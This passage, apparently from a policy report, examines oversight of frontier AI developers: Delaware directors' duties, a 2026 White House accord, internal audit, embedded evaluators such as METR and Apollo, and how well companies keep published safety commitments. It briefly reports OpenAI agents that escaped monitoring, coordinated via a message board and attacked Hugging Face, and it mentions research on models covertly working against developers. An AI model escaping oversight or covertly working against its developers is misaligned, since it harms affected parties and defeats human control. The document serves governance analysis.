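OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have developed a duty for directors to oversee the company. It takes its name from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into its payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the problem. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. A claimant has to prove one of two things:

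- the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system that would bring serious problems to their attention;
- they had such a system but consciously failed to use it, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

In either case, the claimant must show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* described this kind of claim as possibly the hardest to win in company law.

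Another obstacle is that the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder who sues on its behalf must normally first show that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue, and any damages go to the company. People harmed by an AI model who own no shares can't sue under this duty, though they may have other claims.

Claimants do sometimes get past the first stage. In 2015 three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for discussing it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim against the directors go ahead because food safety was essential to the business. Two years later, a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5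 million.

A frontier developer whose directors had never discussed model safety would be in much the same position as Blue Bell. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for the subject and procedures for briefing them, which makes the first kind of claim hard to win even if the committees achieve very little. The second kind depends on what the directors knew. If nobody told the SSC about the agents' behaviour in May and June 2026, its members can't have consciously ignored it. They would be more exposed if another breach exploited a weakness reported to them in the July review.

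Since a 2023 case involving McDonald's, Delaware courts have applied the duty to officers as well. An executive who hears of a serious danger in their own area and deliberately keeps it from the board could therefore also face a claim.

The duty rarely forces a particular safety decision, because courts ask whether directors made an honest effort, not whether they decided well. Suppose a committee reads a report on a model whose safety is in doubt, questions the testers and votes to release it. If the model later causes a disaster, the minutes of that meeting will help protect the members who voted for release. They would have been just as safe from a claim if they had voted to delay. The duty gives directors a strong reason to ask for reports and hold meetings, but it then leaves them largely free to decide either way. A claimant also usually sues only once the harm has happened.

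Delaware's judges are also more willing to punish directors for tolerating illegal conduct than for taking a bad business risk. For roughly this reason, a judge in 2009 dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Before 2026, directors could have described a dangerous but lawful model as one more business risk. California's act makes that harder, because a board that knowingly let the company break its own published framework would now be tolerating a breach of the law. This may worry directors more than a $1 million fine on the company, and it gives them another reason to prefer a framework that is hard to violate.

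### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord is one page long and, as Crowell & Moring describe it, sets out four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or reaching systems they shouldn't;
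2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent outside auditor who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

This is more specific about structure than California's act, which doesn't require a board committee or an auditor. But it is much weaker as law, because nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into legislation.

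The committee oversees and receives reports, but the accord does not give it the power to stop a release. OpenAI's SSC already has that power, but the SSC belongs to the nonprofit parent, so it may not count as a committee of the commercial company's own board. Anthropic could use its two-member safety and risk committee to meet the requirement. For a signatory with no such body, a committee that hears directly from an auditor would be a real change.

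The signatories had agreed on deadlines by early December. Company representatives met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement relayed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

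The wording on the board committee is looser. The companies "will aim" to have one meet by 31 January to review their compliance with the accord. An auditor hired at the end of the year would have about a month to prepare material for the committee, so the first meeting will probably deal more with plans than findings.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards, which could expose them to claims under competition law. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement among rivals on what an auditor should check probably carries little legal risk. An agreement to hold back dangerous models for a fixed period would be harder to defend, even though it would remove the fear that a competitor will release one first, which is a common reason for releasing them.

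## Can internal audit and outside evaluators show whether these bodies work?

Internal audit and outside evaluators can show part of whether these bodies work. Internal auditors could tell directors whether staff followed the safety framework, but as of 2024 no frontier developer seemed to have internal auditors. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Most of the evaluators' known tasks concern the models, and few concern the executives and committees who decide what to do with the models.

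### What directors can't see for themselves

Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) while heading a university department, and Vas Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee while running a drug company. Neither has weeks to spend reading test logs, so part-time directors like them depend on executives for information. Executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear, as Schuett points out. They can also mislead a board without meaning to. Before the Hugging Face breach, the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or did not see why it mattered, so even an honest briefing might have left it out.

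Many large companies use the three lines model to deal with this problem. Product teams are the first line, and the risk and compliance specialists who challenge them are the second. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two manage risk well. It takes no part in building products and usually reports to the board through the audit committee.

Suppose a chief risk officer tells the board that thieves are unlikely to steal a model's weights. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that estimate, and might point out that the people who made it never tried to break in. Outside auditors and regulators add another check.

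| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic | Missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and sell the models | Research and product teams | Research and product teams | |
| Monitor and challenge | Safety teams under Saachi Jain; the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO); staff who criticise draft Risk Reports | Whether OpenAI still has a single Preparedness team |
| Internal audit of safety | None known | None known | Whether either company has set one up since 2024 |
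| Oversee for the board | The SSC | The safety and risk committee | What either committee hears, and when |
| Check from outside | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire, Transluce | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Who can end their access |

Schuett found no internal audit units, but he used only public information, so a company may have had one without announcing it. The internal teams that the White House accord calls for by 31 December could partly fill the gap if they report to directors rather than to the managers whose controls they check.

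Anthropic also blurs the first two lines, because the RSO both approves releases and receives complaints about them.

### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett's argument depends on five premises:

1. Some of a developer's risk assessments will be wrong. The dangers are new, there is little history to learn from, and the methods are much less sophisticated than those in aviation or nuclear power.
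2. The people who make the assessments have reasons to overlook the mistakes. They often test models they helped to build, and a finding that safeguards are inadequate could lead to a very expensive pause.
3. Some mistakes will go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.
4. The board has to oversee these risks, but it gets its information from the executives it oversees.
5. Auditors who are independent of management could find the mistakes and tell the board. They could also hear from employees who were afraid to speak to their own managers.

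The events of 2026 support the first four. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face and was not monitoring it. An auditor who asked in June which tests the monitors covered could have discovered the lack of monitoring without foreseeing how the agents would escape. But an auditor working through a yearly plan might not have reached the cyber tests by June.

The fifth premise is the least certain. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. Schuett himself says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

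He also accepts that auditors slow things down. He thinks GPT-4's release could have slipped by weeks or months if they had found serious flaws in OpenAI's assessment of the model. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett thinks the benefits outweigh these problems, but he wants outside auditors as well, partly because managers may capture the internal ones.

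### Setting up the unit

Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions that Schuett left open, starting with what auditors should examine. Auditors could examine a model, for instance by checking whether tests of its dangerous abilities accurately measure what it can do. This kind of audit assesses the danger most directly, but it requires rare specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date fastest.

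Auditing the surrounding systems, such as monitoring and access controls, is cheaper because ordinary IT auditors already know how to do much of the work. It can show whether the company would notice misuse, but not how dangerous the model is.

Auditing governance means checking whether the right people made a decision with the right information. It is the cheapest option and its findings last longest, but a company's documents can look good while its practices are bad. In 2017, hackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through known flaws that staff had not fixed, even though the company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents.

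The company must also decide whether its own staff or an outside firm should do the internal audit. Its own staff know the organisation and can keep secrets inside it, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to very sensitive information and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists gives the most flexibility, provided it is clear who is responsible for what. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from using an outside firm in 2018 to doing most of the work in-house by 2024.

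Gomez and colleagues treat reporting to the board as part of the definition of internal audit, so they don't offer alternatives. OpenAI has two boards, so it would still have to choose which one its auditors report to. Auditors who reported to the SSC would reach the people who can halt a release, and would give that committee its own analysts. At Anthropic, the natural choice is the safety and risk committee. Sending the trustees a copy of the auditors' reports would help them judge the directors they appoint.

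Timing is a harder problem because high-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, while major AI models were coming out about every 110 days when Gomez and colleagues wrote. About three releases would pass between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing doubts about it. An auditor who started on the day of that announcement would have reported after customers had the model. Software that checks controls continuously would be faster, but it is expensive and someone has to check the software too.

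Finally, auditors need to interview staff and see incident records and system logs to learn what a company does, because policies and organisation charts show only what it intends. If a company withholds this access, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed, but not whether anyone uses it. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but audits found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

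Model weights are so valuable to thieves that even auditors should see them only under strict conditions, such as on computers with no outside connection or way to copy files. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, access to two models' hidden reasoning for a fixed period and at a limited rate. Auditors who don't get enough access should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

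### Auditing one release

Suppose OpenAI has released a model with High cyber ability, and an internal auditor wants to know whether the decision followed the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Using the kinds of evidence that Gomez and colleagues list, the auditor might proceed like this:

1. List what the framework required. For this model, that includes tests with pass marks set in advance, a Capabilities Report, a Safeguards Report and a decision by the chief executive or a delegate.
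2. Check the dates. Say staff decided in March that a score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks would point to Critical ability. The model scored 64% on 10 April, and the next day someone raised the mark to 70%. There could be a good reason, such as faulty tasks, but the auditor would want evidence of it from someone who didn't need the model to pass.
3. Compare the digital fingerprint of the model that staff tested with that of the model customers received. If staff trained the model further after the tests, the results may no longer apply.
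4. Read the SAG's recommendation and the minutes, then interview the members separately. The auditor is looking for objections that nobody answered and for facts that never reached the decision-maker.
5. Find out whether the safeguards worked in practice. Logs can show whether monitoring was running. Reports from red teams can show whether engineers fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the exact prompts that the testers had used.

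The auditor then writes up each finding with a severity rating and a recommendation, and management names someone to fix the problem. In this example, the main finding might be that staff moved the pass mark after seeing the score and didn't tell the SAG. The directors would learn that the advice behind the release was based on a misleading result, though this wouldn't prove the model was dangerous.

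If the SAG had made no recommendation, the release would not have breached OpenAI's rules, because the company's leadership may decide without the group. An auditor who checked only for compliance would have to pass the release. But internal auditors also assess whether controls are well designed, so a good one would warn the board that this rule makes the SAG's review optional.

The auditor could also check whether the framework had ever stopped or changed an earlier release. The SSC's two formal requests for delay might count as examples. If the framework had not stopped or changed any of twenty releases, either every model had been safe enough or the framework was not restraining anyone.

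Such work takes a modest amount of staff time. In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days to audit cyber evaluations, 100 for the filters that block harmful output and 80 for incident response. At 220 working days a year, the three audits would take one person about a year and a quarter.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Internal auditors report to the board, so the public seldom learns what they found. Embedded evaluators come from outside the company and can publish their findings. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his promise of "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team that would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

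Anthropic gave six people from METR inside access in October. They have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can publicly object to any removal it thinks is unjustified, without revealing the removed material.

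Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. For a similar reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

Not every outside evaluator at Anthropic has these rights. METR is the only one of them in the top of three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so the public might never see a result the company disliked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early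 talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI had already tried a more restrictive version. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers' computers stayed in the building.

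On 16 November the company announced a larger pilot in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
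- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

| | OpenAI's summer pilot | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six from Apollo Research, plus three other organisations |
| Access | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Broadly that of in-house risk assessors | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
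| Publication | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators disclosing it | METR's own assessments, without prior approval | Public reports; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
| Duration | Three weeks | "Permanent", in Amodei's words | Four months for Apollo |

The November terms fall short of the "employee level" access Altman promised. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but also concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The difference matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected, because an employee can often check another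 team's files, while someone with access for one agreed question has to ask the company first.

The evaluators have the right to look and to publish, but no known power to delay a release. It is also unclear whether anything stops Anthropic from ending METR's access. Gyges argued in September that the company could revoke any authority METR had there. The October terms protect METR's freedom to publish, but press accounts of them don't mention protection against removal. Expelling METR would attract attention, which gives Anthropic some reason not to do it. OpenAI could let its pilot end without expelling anyone. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives its team four months, which would run out in mid-March 2027 if work began on the day of the announcement.

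### The planned standards body

So far, each company has chosen its own evaluators and set its own terms. A common standards body could change that. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had proposed something similar in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

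The group's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 gives the fullest account of what happened next in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected publicly. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

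SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety commitments. That could help auditors a great deal, because they would now have to decide for themselves what OpenAI means when it says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

The companies are modeling SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. But most brokers who deal with the public have to join that authority, and a government agency supervises it. SAFA would have neither advantage, and its planners don't expect Meta or many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also fear that SAFA could keep smaller competitors out. The planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to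 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The reported candidates for scientific adviser show how few people the field has to choose from. They include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's SSC. Barnes could end up advising the body that accredits METR. These people are only candidates, and the companies had not approached everyone on the list.

Others want a body that the companies don't control. In October, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI models with cyber abilities. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

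### Doubts about outside checking

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may judge it leniently. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, but this doesn't cover friendships or the wish to be invited back. Still, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in October, so dependence hasn't stopped them from criticising the company. It would still be better if someone other than the company chose its evaluators. An accreditation body could do this, but its choices wouldn't be very convincing if the same companies ran it.

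There are also too few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, two researchers found several new weaknesses in three weeks, which partly weakens his objection. But the result also fits his warning that small teams find real problems only in the areas they have time to reach. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

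Secrecy limits what the public can conclude. CNA reports that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors, and an attacker could use a detailed list of flaws. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer pilot, while the public got a summary. Because the evaluators couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions, readers couldn't tell whether any problems had been removed. METR's right to object publicly to Anthropic's cuts solves most of this problem without revealing the secrets.

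It remains unclear whether auditors and evaluators will examine conduct or only documents. Embedded evaluators are better placed to examine conduct because they can watch a system in use and talk to the people who run it. But the tasks OpenAI has given them concern models, tests and monitoring, and none is known to cover how the SAG reaches its recommendations or what the SSC asks of management. METR's remit at Anthropic covers safety practices and incidents, so it could examine whether the directors heard of a problem in time.

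Internal auditors could ask the same question at either company, but they would report the answer to the directors. If the auditors found that a safety committee had been passive, its own members might be the first to read that finding, and the public would probably not learn of it unless an outsider was also allowed to see the minutes.

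## How well do companies keep the safety commitments they have published?

Outsiders often can't tell how well companies keep their safety commitments, because most concern decisions that companies make in private. Where they can check, the record is mixed. Twelve companies published the safety frameworks they had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, but at least six others missed the deadline and still had none a year later. Four leading developers have also weakened earlier pledges to pause.

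### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More had joined by February 2025, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records. The law firm Freshfields summarises what each company agreed to do:

- develop internal accountability and governance frameworks, keep reviewing them and give them sufficient resources;
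- publish a safety framework that explains how it will measure the risks of its frontier models;
- set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and give details before a summit in France in early 2025;
- not develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below those thresholds;
- be open about how it is carrying out these commitments.

Four major developers had agreed at an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to let outsiders test their models before release. Three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

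Critics of AI companies complain that a safety promise was inadequate, that the company broke it, or that the company changed it before it fell due. A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others. For example, a company might promise an outside audit every December. If the auditor looks only at paperwork, the company may keep its promise without making anyone safer. If no auditor comes, the company has broken its promise. If it deletes the promise in November, it hasn't broken its word, but there is still no audit.

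The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check, because it required a document by a certain date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised in 2026) counts twelve companies that published one and names six signatories that had not, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The promise of sufficient resources is much harder to check, because the Seoul text sets no minimum. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, has no known full-time staff, but OpenAI could say that part-time directors are enough.

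### What companies say about their own governance

The Seoul commitments left companies to design their own governance. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, recorded what each framework said about it. These are some of the more specific promises, with the evidence an outsider would need to check them:

| Company | Promise | Evidence that the company kept it |
|---|---|---|
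| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews test results and advises; the SSC may review decisions | The SAG's recommendations and the SSC's minutes |
| Anthropic | An officer approves decisions on training and release; outsiders check about once a year whether staff followed procedure | The outside reviewers' reports |
| Microsoft | The framework is subject to independent internal audit | The audit plan and findings |
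| Amazon | Testers report any model that crosses a threshold to named senior executives | The testers' reports |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | A management committee oversees frontier AI; outside auditors check compliance every year | The auditors' reports |
| Naver (South Korea) | The board or its risk committee makes the final decision | Board minutes |
| NVIDIA | Staff hold regular safety drills | Records of the drills |

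Companies would normally keep most of this evidence internal. Google DeepMind's commitments are even harder to check because version 3.0 of its framework no longer specifies who is responsible. The company replaced the three councils named in the previous version with an "appropriate governance function".

### Scoring the texts

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the standard is deliberately higher than current practice in AI. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention, then 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% as the detail improves, and 100% if nothing is missing. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores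 for consistency.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards and monitoring, and governance.

| Part of governance | Weight | OpenAI's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 28% | 7.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Audit | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Oversight | 20% | 45% | 9.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
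| Transparency | 5% | 53% | 2.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 35.3 |

The study rounds this to 35%. OpenAI scored 32%, 28% and 38% on the other three groups, and the average of the four is 33%.

OpenAI's 45% for oversight is the average of 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions and 0% for having a governing body outside the board. The committee criterion counts for 2.5% of the total (half of a fifth of a quarter). If OpenAI deleted every mention of the SSC from its framework, its overall score would fall by only about two points, from 33% to 31%. The SAG also gets 90% on its own criterion, although the chief executive may reject its advice. The individual scores are more useful than the total for judging whether anyone can stop a release.

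Anthropic came first overall with 34%, and OpenAI was second. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, while Google DeepMind's 12% was the third-lowest score. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to treat G42's high ranking with some caution.

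Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic would probably do better on this now, since its October 2026 terms let METR publish without approval.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis. They suggest that companies could borrow governance methods from banks or airlines but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If so, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, because risk committees and internal auditors already exist.

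### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade. On its scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2.

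| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

(The Index gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text.)

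Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B therefore partly reflects how it treats employees who report problems. The question of who can stop a release is covered mainly under safety frameworks. In that section, the reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. The institute also found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

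Reviewers compared what companies promised on whistleblowing with how they behaved, which is closer to a test of compliance than anything in the SaferAI study. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy on paper but had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

Not For Private Gain's 2026 review checked whether OpenAI was complying with its agreements with the two attorneys general. Although the campaign studied only one company, it lacked the documents to judge several of the promises.

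### Why the graders disagree

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study but well below it in the Index. AI Lab Watch, a website that also rates companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only what frameworks commit a company to do, and that Meta's was more explicit about how harm could occur and how it would monitor models after release. The other two graders also gave credit for things like safety research, and Google DeepMind publishes more of it.

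The gap is wider for xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 58% for risk culture, the second-highest score of the twelve, because xAI took a serious tone in it, mentioned surveying employees and promised to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both could be right, since Stelling and colleagues graded the document, not whether xAI had the staff to carry it out.

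The graders also assessed different versions of company policies. The SaferAI study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Index covers the new policy, but its evidence ends more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not cover the summer's events.

All the graders agree that Anthropic and OpenAI do better than most companies. But their findings aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence to assess frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades.

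### Promises that changed between editions

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. One of them, xAI, said in February 2025 that it would have outsiders test its safeguards and would notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

xAI's draft framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI could say that a draft binds nobody. But it also released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and test results), despite having committed to share such results. That looks like a broken promise, at least at the time of release.

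Google DeepMind previously defined one threshold for automated AI research partly as doubling the pace of progress seen between 2020 and 2024. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues say neither company gave a clear public justification for these changes. They accept that some may reflect lessons learned, or may have altered the text but not what staff do. A log giving the reason for each change would help outsiders identify these cases.

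### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break OpenAI's rules?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was being cautious and lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Sam Altman was less guarded, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

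The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse when a model has High cyber ability. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which California's Senate Bill 53 had made illegal five weeks earlier.

OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's experts, including the SAG, agreed that the model lacked it.

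Among the critics, Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, because a misaligned model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do harm. But the company admitted to Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. So it used an uncertain result to avoid a safeguard, even though it had earlier treated uncertainty about the model's cyber ability as a reason to be careful.

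The critics have a stronger point about timing. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model, so outsiders could not object before the release. It could have amended the framework first, as California's law allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires companies to follow a plan they choose themselves and be honest about it.

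California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the legal question was still open when Nolan reported on it. OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework for the California law, so a similar dispute today would depend partly on different wording.

In July, Calvin and Johnston also told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until GPT-6 Astra in September. In both disputes, whether a promise applied depended on how OpenAI classified its own model.

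### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic had to pause training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed this promise. Anthropic now commits to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors.

The old pledge was weaker than many people remember. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50%, partly because it was vaguer about models already in use, for which Anthropic promised only to reduce the risk promptly to an acceptable level. Under version 2.2, Anthropic also "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. Still, unless Anthropic chose to use that exception, the normal response to inadequate safeguards was to stop, whatever competitors did.

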